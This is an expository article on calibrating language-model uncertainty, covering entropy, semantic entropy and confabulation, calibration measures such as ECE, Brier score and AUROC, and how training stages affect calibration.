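# Calibration of Language Model Uncertainty and Entropy as an Early Warning of Errors

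## What entropy, confidence and confabulation mean

A language model's uncertainty is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that a reader can take as the probability that an answer is correct. This number is useful because a language model writes fluently whether or not it has the information it needs, so the wording of an answer gives little help in judging it. Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that poor calibration may lead users to trust faulty outputs and doubt accurate ones. In their preregistered tests of commercial models, confidence exceeded accuracy on average.

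Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its options. A language model produces such a distribution at every step, so entropy could give an early warning of errors with little extra computation. If the probability is spread over many answers, the one about to appear is probably a guess. This works for only some errors, and explaining which ones requires a few definitions.

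### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the software draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36.

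Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. The random seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, settles which one comes out. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides each score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the odds are 9 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1 and the more likely token's probability rises to 0.988. At temperature 2, the odds shrink to 3 to 1 and its probability falls to 0.75. Microsoft's reference for its hosted models gives a temperature range of 0 to 2, with a default of 1. It lists nucleus sampling as an alternative, which samples only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability.

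In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew several answers at temperature 1 to see how much the answers varied, and one at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt.

The meaning of a model's token probabilities depends on its training. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so its probabilities estimate how a text would continue. Post-training on instructions, human preferences or rewards turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, and shifts these probabilities towards whatever that training favoured. In both cases, a token's probability is not by definition the probability that a statement is true. For example, if most texts repeat a mistake, a model that predicts text well will give the mistake a high probability.

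### Entropy and its units

For options with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The term $-\ln p_i$ is the surprise at seeing option $i$, which is zero when the option is certain and grows as it becomes less likely. Entropy, $H$, is the average surprise, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Two options at 0.9 and 0.1 contribute 0.9 × 0.105 and 0.1 × 2.303, for a total of 0.325 nats, most of it from the unlikely option. Four options at 0.25 each give ln 4, or 1.386 nats. $N$ equally likely options give ln $N$, the highest entropy that $N$ options can have. The quantity $e^H$ is an effective number of options, about 1.4 in the first example and 4 in the second.

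Some papers, including *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), use base-2 logarithms and report entropy in bits. One bit is 0.693 nats. In that paper, the maximum entropy for five sampled answers, reached when all five differ, is 2.32 bits, or 1.609 nats. Readers therefore need to check the base before applying one paper's threshold to another's results. Entropy also depends on temperature. A distribution of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the entropy to 0.562 nats, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces the entropy to 0.066 nats, although the model's information hasn't changed.

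One can compute entropy over the next token, over whole answers as strings of text, or over the meanings of answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, so entropy over strings counts harmless rewording as uncertainty. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping sampled answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. The examples below assume this grouping, so each "answer" is a distinct meaning.

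### Why an entropy is not a confidence

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* states the usual reading, that lower entropy indicates higher confidence. This is fine as a loose description, but it doesn't always hold numerically, because entropy depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers as well as on how likely the top answer is.

Entropy alone does not determine the probability of the top answer. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 nats. If the top answer stays at 0.5 but the rest is divided among ten rivals at 0.05 each, the entropy rises to 1.844 nats. Distributions with very different top probabilities can also have nearly the same entropy. For example, a top answer at 0.85 with six rivals at 0.025 each has an entropy of 0.691 nats, almost exactly that of the even split between two answers.

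| Top answer | Rivals | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one at 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | ten at 0.05 | 1.844 |
| 0.85 | six at 0.025 | 0.691 |

Some papers therefore define uncertainty and confidence separately. *LUQ* (2024), a paper on uncertainty in long texts, follows Lin and colleagues in defining uncertainty as the spread of possible predictions for an input and confidence as a property of one particular prediction. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) defines an uncertainty measure as a function that can return any real number, and uses a separate symbol for confidence measures.

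A raw entropy cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated because it is not a probability of being correct, and it can even be greater than 1 (1.844, for example). Researchers first have to map entropies to probabilities of being correct, using questions with known answers. If 80% of the answers with an entropy near 0.3 were right, the map gives an entropy of 0.3 a confidence of 0.8, which can then be tested on new questions. I expect such a map to hold only for the model, temperature and type of question used to make it.

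Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its numerical level. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being chance. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If every answer has a confidence of 0.6, calibration is perfect, but the scores don't help find the 40 errors. If right answers have a confidence of 0.99 and wrong ones 0.98, discrimination is perfect, but the average confidence is about 0.99 while accuracy is 0.60. Answers can also be ranked by entropy, with low entropy treated as high confidence, so entropy may discriminate well before anyone has calibrated it.

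### Confabulation

"Hallucination" is now used for nearly every kind of language model error. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for one kind, a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on G12C, a mutant form of the KRAS protein. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the Oxford group's blog post explaining its paper, suggests a simple test, which is to ask again with another seed and see whether the answer changes.

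If the two answers come up equally often, the entropy over them is 0.693 nats. This value is calculated for the question, so it is the same whichever answer the user receives, and a warning based on it will be attached to the correct answer half the time. Even when entropy works as intended, it flags answers that the model could easily have got wrong, and some of those are right.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from errors with other causes. A model may have learned a falsehood from bad data, such as a common misconception, and will then repeat it under every seed. It may "lie", as they put it, because training rewarded the falsehood. Or it may fail systematically at reasoning or at applying what it learned to a new setting. In all these cases the model can give the same wrong answer consistently and with high probability, so the error has low entropy. For example, a model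 that wrongly answered G12D to the Sotorasib question every time would have an entropy of zero on that question.

Arbitrariness is a matter of degree, so the boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests, and any detector has to set a threshold. For example, if a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95 and a single alternative with probability 0.05, the entropy is 0.199 nats. The answer changes with the seed about one time in twenty, but ten samples would show no variation in roughly 60% of attempts.

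### Lack of knowledge and several good answers

A model's distribution can be spread out because the model lacks knowledge or because the task itself is uncertain. Researchers commonly call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, and more data or a better model can reduce it. They call the second kind aleatoric. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin flip, where no further context or training would let a model improve on a prediction of 50% for heads.

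For language models, the more common case is a question with several good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert. Any desert animal is a correct answer, so a model that knows deserts well will divide its probability among many of them. If it gives $N$ answers a probability of $1/N$ each, the entropy is ln $N$. Another question in the paper asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that names each faction half the time is always right, but its entropy is 0.693 nats, the same as in the Sotorasib case.

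To test how ambiguity affects uncertainty methods, Goloburda and colleagues built 539 triplets of related questions. Each triplet has one version with a single correct answer, one with several valid answers, and one with essential information removed. They scored 16 methods on five models by how much the remaining answers improved as they discarded the most uncertain ones, on a scale where 0 is random discarding and 1 is a perfect ranking. Average token entropy scored 0.593 on the single-answer questions and 0.405 on those with several valid answers. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, also fell, from 0.589 to 0.429. Grouping would not be expected to prevent this drop, because valid answers to the same question can differ in meaning.

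On the versions with missing information, the methods erred in the opposite direction. The models seldom asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered it, and the uncertainty scores were lower than on questions the models had simply got wrong. Goloburda and colleagues note that ambiguity also fits the two-way split badly, because it lies in the input but a clarifying question can remove it. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the traditional split too crude for language models in general.

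Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, does not always produce high entropy. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes a model without the answer as tending towards a more uniform distribution, but *The Origins of Stochasticity* adds that niche technical questions, or questions about events after training, can also lead to overconfident wrong predictions. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and a single entropy value cannot distinguish them. Entropy is most useful for questions that have one right answer and on which a model without that answer gives varying responses.

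### Three points at which a warning can come

The earliest chance to predict an error comes before the model generates the first answer token. By then the model has processed the prompt and computed its hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the probability distribution over the next token. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from hidden states, can try to predict from them whether the answer will be right. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether a model has enough knowledge to answer a given query. A warning at this stage takes almost no extra compute and can stop a bad answer before it starts, but it can't be based on the answer itself, which hasn't been written yet.

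During generation, the model produces a new distribution for each token, and each distribution has its own entropy. In the Sotorasib answer, most tokens might be nearly certain, with the uncertainty concentrated where the model has to choose between C and D, so a monitor could react at that token. With reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first, one can also pause partway and estimate the answer entropy, the entropy over the final answers the model would give if it continued from there. Token entropy can miss errors. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) computed it at every step while models wrote programs, and found that its values overlapped substantially between programs that passed their tests and programs that failed.

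The last opportunity to catch an error before the user sees it comes after the system has sampled several full answers. If the answers conflict, the system can abstain (decline to answer or pass the question on) or look for evidence with a search engine. This warning is early only for the user, because the system has already done the computation for every sample.

For people outside the companies that run the models, which of these is possible often depends on access. Probes require hidden states, and exact token entropies require the full distribution. Microsoft's documentation in July 2025 listed token log-probabilities and temperature among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support. Support has varied since. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported an error to the same effect for models in the GPT-5 series, while GPT-5.1 still returned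 some values. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 states that the model rejects any temperature other than the default. A user of such a model can still send the same question ten times and count how often each answer appears.

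## How calibration is measured

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. A single answer is right or wrong, and a confidence of 0.7 is compatible with either. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a paper on reasoning models, give the standard definition. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the confidence. A system is calibrated when, for every confidence level $q$ that it uses,

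$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid p = q) = q$$

The condition has to hold at each level of confidence separately. Suppose a system reports 0.9 confidence on half of its questions and 0.5 on the other half, and answers 70% of each half correctly. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, but every confidence value it reports is off by 0.2.

Calibration is defined over an unlimited supply of questions, but a real test has a few hundred or a few thousand. Many confidence values occur only once, so every measure of calibration is an estimate that depends on how it pools nearby values.

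To compare the measures, suppose two systems answer the same ten questions and both get the same six right. System A reports a confidence of 0.6 every time. System B reports 0.99 on the six right answers and 0.95 on the four wrong ones.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. System A has one point, exactly on the diagonal at (0.6, 0.6). System B has two points if the bins are narrow enough, one just above the diagonal at (0.99, 1) and one far below it at (0.95, 0).

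Reliability diagrams can also show how training changes calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) plots them for questions in Yoruba before and after instruction tuning. The points moved right but not up, which means that confidence rose without an increase in accuracy. A diagram should also show how many answers each bin contains, because a point far from the diagonal may represent only three answers.

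Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in a bin. System A's ECE is 0. System B's depends on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, a common choice, 0.95 and 0.99 both fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.974 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.374. Fifty bins put the two values in separate bins, and the ECE becomes 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.386. With twenty bins, 0.95 sits exactly on a boundary, and the result depends on which side the software puts it.

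The gap between 0.374 and 0.386 is small, but binning can change the ECE by much more. The system that reports 0.9 and 0.5 while getting 70% right at both levels has an ECE of 0 with one bin and 0.2 with two. Overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out before the formula takes the absolute value, so splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it.

Very narrow bins can make a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated system's confidence values all lie close to 0.7 and every answer has its own bin, the gap is about 0.3 for a right answer and 0.7 for a wrong one. The ECE is then about 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and the number of questions. Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of answers, which avoids nearly empty bins, but the ECE still depends on both numbers.

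Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each bin's gap, averages the squares with the same weights, and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more influence. System B scores 0.374 with one bin and 0.601 with two, because the gap of 0.95 on its wrong answers then dominates the average.

RMS error can't be lower than ECE when both are calculated on the same bins. Huang and colleagues, who credit RMS error to a 2019 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, report an RMS error of 0.071 and an ECE of 0.317 for one fine-tuned model. They must have used different bins for the two measures or a nonstandard formula for one of them, so readers shouldn't compare that RMS figure with one from another paper.

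SmoothECE replaces bins with a moving average. For each answer, it takes the signed gap between correctness and confidence and spreads it over neighbouring confidence values with a bell-shaped weight. It then averages these curves over all answers and integrates the absolute value of the result from 0 to 1. Because the weighting is smooth, a tiny change in one confidence value changes the result only slightly, whereas binned ECE can jump when a value crosses a bin boundary. The width of the bell corresponds to the bin width, and the method automatically chooses the width that equals the resulting error. For System B, both are 0.374. A bell that wide covers 0.95 and 0.99 together, so the slight underconfidence on the right answers offsets some of the overconfidence on the wrong ones, as it does in a single bin.

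All of these measures give System A a perfect score, although its confidence is useless for finding its four errors. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case, in which a model predicts its average accuracy for every question. It also occurs in practice. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small personal project posted on a forum, found that ECE ranked GPT-4o as the best-calibrated model because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy.

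### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

The Brier score needs no bins, and lower scores are better. System A scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. System B scores 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.361, which is worse than always reporting 0.5 (0.25) or drawing confidence at random between 0 and 1 (0.333 on average).

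The Brier score rewards honest reporting because its expected value is lowest (best) when the reported confidence equals the probability of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25.

The Brier score splits into three parts. Group the answers by confidence, so that group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the answers, all with confidence $p_k$, and has accuracy $a_k$. If $a$ is the overall accuracy, then

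$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. It is the square of the RMS calibration error on the same groups. The resolution term measures how much the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the system is right, and is largest at 50% accuracy. The split is exact when all answers in a group share one confidence value. If the values within a group vary, their spread adds further terms.

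| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| System B | 0.361 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.361 |

System B has the highest resolution possible at 60% accuracy, and its entire Brier score comes from miscalibration. If its answers on other questions are also wrong at 0.95 and right at 0.99, replacing those values with 0 and 1 reduces the Brier score to 0. Replacing values this way doesn't help System A, because all ten answers have the same value and would all get the same new one. Relabelling can often fix poor calibration when the confidence scores rank answers well, but fixing poor ranking requires a better confidence score.

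### Ranking and abstention

AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. System B gives the right answer the higher confidence in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. Every pair is a tie for System A, and each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.5. Any change that preserves the order does not change AUROC, so System B would still score 1 if it reported 0.51 for right answers and 0.50 for wrong ones, or 0.02 and 0.01. Researchers can therefore compute AUROC directly from raw entropies.

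System A scores better on ECE and System B scores better on AUROC. However, the answers to which System B assigns 0.95 are always wrong, so a user who reads that score as a probability will trust a wrong answer. Papers that report only one of the two measures leave out either how well confidence matches accuracy or how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, whereas a system in use has just one. Rejection accuracy is closer to what a user would experience. It is the accuracy on the answers that remain after the system abstains on a fixed share of questions, starting with the most uncertain. If System B abstains on one question in five, it drops two wrong answers and gets six of the remaining eight right, for a rejection accuracy of 0.75. If it abstains on two in five, all six remaining answers are right. System A can only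 abstain at random, so its expected accuracy stays at 0.6.

AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve, is the accuracy of the answers kept, averaged over all rejection rates. Farquhar and colleagues report both AURAC and AUROC in their work on semantic entropy. As the number of answers kept falls from ten to one, System B's accuracy is 0.6, 0.667, 0.75, 0.857 and then 1 six times, which averages 0.887. System A's average is 0.6.

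A model that gets six out of ten answers right can reach an AURAC of at most 0.887. A model that gets nine out of ten right scores about 0.9 even if its confidence score is worthless, because abstaining at random leaves its accuracy unchanged. AURAC thus rewards accuracy as well as ranking, which is reasonable when judging a whole product but misleading when judging an uncertainty method. The scale that Goloburda and colleagues used starts at random discarding, so it adjusts for the model's initial accuracy.

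| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin | 0 | 0.374 |
| ECE, two bins | 0 | 0.386 |
| RMS calibration error, two bins | 0 | 0.601 |
| SmoothECE | 0 | 0.374 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.361 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURAC | 0.6 | 0.887 |

### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Accuracy also affects ECE and the Brier score. Suppose System B gets eight questions right instead of six and still reports 0.99 when right and 0.95 when wrong. Its one-bin ECE falls from 0.374 to 0.182 and its Brier score from 0.361 to 0.181, while its AUROC stays at 1. Its confidence still drops only slightly when it is wrong, and the calibration figures improved only because it made fewer errors.

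Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that this effect distorts many published comparisons between models. Their simplest case is a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$. Then

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

If a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$, and $q$ is above 0.5, the Brier score falls as accuracy rises. ECE also falls as long as the model is overconfident. For example, at $q = 0.9$, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the ECE from 0.3 to 0.1 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17.

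They then allow confidence to vary. Suppose two models have the same distribution of confidence on right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and the same distribution on wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. If both are overconfident in every bin, the more accurate model's ECE is lower by the difference in accuracy times $(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$. For System B, this is 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.192, which is the drop in ECE from 0.374 to 0.182.

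Their correction, called ACE, compares two models after making their outcomes match, in one of three ways:

- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In their tests this retained a median of 78% of the questions.
- Distribution alignment keeps every answer but reweights the more accurate model's answers to match the other model's accuracy. To bring a model from 80% to 60%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 2.
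- Candidate alignment pools the answers of both models and asks each model to rate every answer in the pool.

One study tested eight pairs of open-weight model settings on five datasets. Some pairs compared a large model with a small one, and others compared a model using extended reasoning with the same model using little or none. A model's confidence was either a number it stated from 0 to 100, the probability it gave to "true" when judging its own answer true or false, or the share of answers that matched the first when it answered ten times.

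Before correction, larger advantages in accuracy went with larger advantages in ECE, with a correlation of −0.67. Correction often reversed which model was better calibrated. Between 0% and 53% of rankings reversed in the comparisons of large and small models, depending on the method, measure and type of alignment, and up to 65% reversed in the comparisons of reasoning modes. Of 120 ECE comparisons, only 28.3% kept the same winner under all three alignments. This figure overstates the disagreement, because a different winner under just one alignment is enough to fail the test, and candidate alignment changes which answers the models rate. Reversals were much rarer where the two models' accuracies differed by less than 0.1.

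A lower ECE doesn't by itself show that a model has a better sense of when its answers are wrong, but the corrected ranking isn't necessarily the true one either. For example, a strong model that reports 0.8 confidence on every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a weak one that reports 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Distribution alignment reweights the strong model's answers to 60% accuracy but leaves its confidence at 0.8, so its ECE rises to 0.2 while the weak model's stays at 0.

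The correction assumes that if a model's accuracy changed, its confidence on right answers and its confidence on wrong answers would each stay the same. The assumption fails for models whose confidence falls as questions get harder, which are the models that calibration measures are meant to reward. Yang and colleagues list this kind of comparability among their conditions and offer ACE as a supplement to the raw scores.

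To check whether a model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, a user should look at its raw calibration on questions like their own. Anyone claiming that larger models or longer reasoning improve self-knowledge should also show that the advantage remains at equal accuracy, and preferably report AUROC as well.

### Open-ended answers

All of these measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, software can check the letter. For open-ended questions, a grader has to decide whether "the KRAS G12C protein" matches a reference answer of "G12C". In one study, Yang and colleagues accepted any answer that matched a listed alias on one set of trivia questions and used a language model to grade answers on another.

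Grading errors distort measured calibration. Suppose a system reports a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, but the grader rejects one right answer in ten because of its wording. Measured accuracy falls to 0.72, and a perfectly calibrated system appears overconfident by 0.08.

When confidence comes from repeated sampling, it also depends on how the answers are grouped. If a model answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "Lyon" three times, the top answer's share is 0.7 if answers with the same meaning are grouped and 0.4 if they are not. Merging answers that differ in meaning has the opposite effect and inflates confidence. Grouping by meaning is also the basis of B-calibration, which is calibration of the model's own distribution over groups of answers.

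Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure called Sem-ECE in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models, had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning, and graded each against a reference answer. They treated the most common meaning as the system's answer and that meaning's share of the samples as its confidence, then computed ECE with the usual formula and ten bins. The method doesn't need access to token probabilities. GPT-5.4 was also one of the five models tested, so any quirk in how it groups its own wording could affect the comparison.

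This share estimates the probability of the model's most likely meaning, which one could know exactly only with unlimited samples. Wang and colleagues stress that this probability measures agreement, not correctness. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement of 0.835 and an accuracy of 0.482. The difference, 0.353, was also its ECE.

With a finite sample, the estimate depends on how one uses the samples. The obvious method, Sem₁, picks the most common meaning and reports its share of the same samples. This share is too high on average, because a meaning that happened to come up often is more likely to be picked. Sem₂ picks the most common meaning in one half of the samples and reports its share of the other half. This removes the upward bias but introduces a downward one, because the meaning it picks is sometimes not the most likely one and so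 tends to have a lower share.

If a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, the target is 0.6. Sem₁ averages 0.647 with ten samples. Sem₂ averages 0.547 when it uses ten samples to pick the answer, with a coin flip to settle ties, and ten more to estimate that answer's probability.

Both biases disappear as the number of samples $n$ grows, very quickly when one answer clearly dominates but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the top two are close. In the experiments, Sem₂ had an ECE no higher than that of Sem₁ in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and it was usually lower by about 0.01 to 0.02.

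A method can give a lower ECE without being more accurate, because any method that underestimates an overconfident model's agreement will make the model look better calibrated. The proofs show that Sem₂ is closer to the true value only when the top two answers are nearly tied, within about 0.09 of each other at 50 samples. With somewhat larger margins, Sem₂ still gives the lower ECE, but does so by overshooting the true value. The gap between the two estimates may be more useful, because it marks questions on which the model's answers are split between two options.

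### Confidence in one response and confidence in the model

Sem-ECE assesses the answer that a model gives most often, but someone who asks once may get a different answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a confidence could refer to. Response calibration compares confidence with the correctness of one particular response. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, $\mu$, the share of right answers over unlimited samples.

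If a model answers the Sotorasib question with G12C half the time and G12D the other half, its expected accuracy is 0.5, so the ideal capability confidence is 0.5 whichever answer appears. The ideal response confidence is 1 for G12C and 0 for G12D. A confidence of 0.5 for every response would also be calibrated over many such questions, but the ideal response confidences would get a better Brier score for single responses.

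The two Brier scores differ by a fixed amount. For a confidence $s$ assigned to a question before anyone sees the response,

$$(s - \mu)^2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(s - c)^2\bigr] - \mu(1-\mu)$$

The last term is the variance of correctness across responses. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time and its confidence is 0.7, the expected response score and the variance are both 0.21, and the capability score is 0. This confidence looks mediocre when scored on single responses, even though it is the best possible forecast of how often the model succeeds.

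One response per question isn't enough to show how likely a model is to answer that question correctly. System A's six right answers out of ten could come from a model with a 60% chance of getting each question right. Its confidence of 0.6 would then be exactly right each time, and its capability Brier score would be 0. The same results could come from a model that always gets six of the questions right and always fails the other four, which would make that score 0.24. The ECE on these ten answers is 0 in both cases. To distinguish such cases, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* reports tests with 100 responses per question, which still leaves a standard error of up to 0.05 on each expected accuracy.

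The choice of target matters most when a system can try more than once. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is $1 - (1-\mu)^k$. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but a forecast based on one failed response would predict failure no matter how many attempts followed.

Yang, Wu and colleagues measured this on 500 competition mathematics problems, treating the correctness of a single response as the model's expected accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error of the forecast rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64 attempts. Over the same range, the error of a probe trained to predict expected accuracy from the model's hidden states fell from 0.047 to 0.013.

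The same experiments show how much of a bad score can come from the overall level of stated confidence. When Olmo-3-7B-Instruct stated its confidence on a verified version of SimpleQA, its capability Brier score was 0.274. Isotonic regression, which fits a map from stated confidence to observed accuracy without reversing the order of any two values, lowered the score to 0.014. Most of that improvement must come from correcting the level, since the map barely changes the ranking. A low score is also easy to reach on this dataset, because a model that is almost always wrong can get one by stating near-zero confidence on every question.

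For reasoning models, Finlay and colleagues connect the two targets to when the model reports its confidence. Before any reasoning, the model has only the prompt, so its confidence can refer only to the chance of solving the question. After the answer, its confidence can also reflect the reasoning and the answer. This limits warnings that come before generation. On the Sotorasib question, the best possible forecast at that point is 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25 against the single response that follows. No probe or entropy measure can improve on that score until the model has begun to choose between C and D.

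## How training changes calibration

Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting text, so any calibration in a base model's answers is a by-product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that people rate highly. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave early evidence that the base model was reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that RLHF made its calibration worse.

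Developers have rarely published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence on individual training stages therefore comes from smaller open-weight models, which outsiders can test before and after each stage.

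Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is not very surprising, because the answer is a single token and pretraining teaches a model to give each next token the right probability. An open question can have thousands of correct wordings, and pretraining doesn't directly train the model to give the right total probability to all of them.

### Why a base model might be calibrated anyway

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation. They start with a collapsing function $B$, which assigns every possible response to a class, for example by its meaning. The probability of class $k$ is the total probability of the responses in it:

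$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z)$$

As in Sem-ECE, the model's answer is the most probable class, and its confidence is that class's probability, estimated by sampling. The model is B-calibrated if, at every confidence level, the fraction of answers that are correct equals the confidence. Semantic calibration is B-calibration with meanings as the classes. A model can be calibrated for one choice of $B$ and not for another.

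Suppose a base model has a confidence of $q = 0.7$ on some set of questions, but its top answer is right on only a share $a = 0.6$ of them. One could modify the model by multiplying the probability of every response in the top class by $e^{\tau}$ and then rescaling all probabilities so that they add up to 1. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprise at the correct text. The modification changes this loss by

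$$\Delta = \ln\bigl(1 - q + q\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\tau$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this curve is $q - a$, so a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy. The best value here is −0.44, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question. If $q$ equals $a$, the loss is already lowest at $\tau = 0$.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove this link for any model, any collapsing function and any set of questions. They call a model locally loss-optimal for a family of modifications if none of them would lower its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly B-calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for modifications of this kind, where $\tau$ may differ from one confidence level to another. An extended version of the theorem covers models that are only close to calibrated. The theorem does not establish whether real models meet either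 condition.

For that, the explanation needs two further steps, both conjectures. One is that after pretraining, no modification that a base model could easily learn would reduce its loss by much. This is much weaker than assuming that the model is as good as it could be. Błasiok and colleagues proved a related result in 2024. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of modifications, then training somewhat larger networks produces a model that none of those modifications would improve by much. But nobody has proved the conjecture for language models as developers train them, and it has to hold for each set of test questions separately, not just on average over all the training text.

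The other conjecture concerns which modifications are easy to learn. A language model can't rescale the probabilities of whole responses directly, so it has to adjust the probability of each token in turn, starting with the first. To do this, it would multiply the token's probability by $1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)g$ and then normalize, where $g$ is the probability that a response continuing from that token will end up in the top class. In the example, a first token that always leads to the top answer gets a factor of 0.64, one that leads there half the time gets 0.82, and one that never does gets 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this adjustment if it has access to the values of $g$. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but the proof doesn't show that training will find it.

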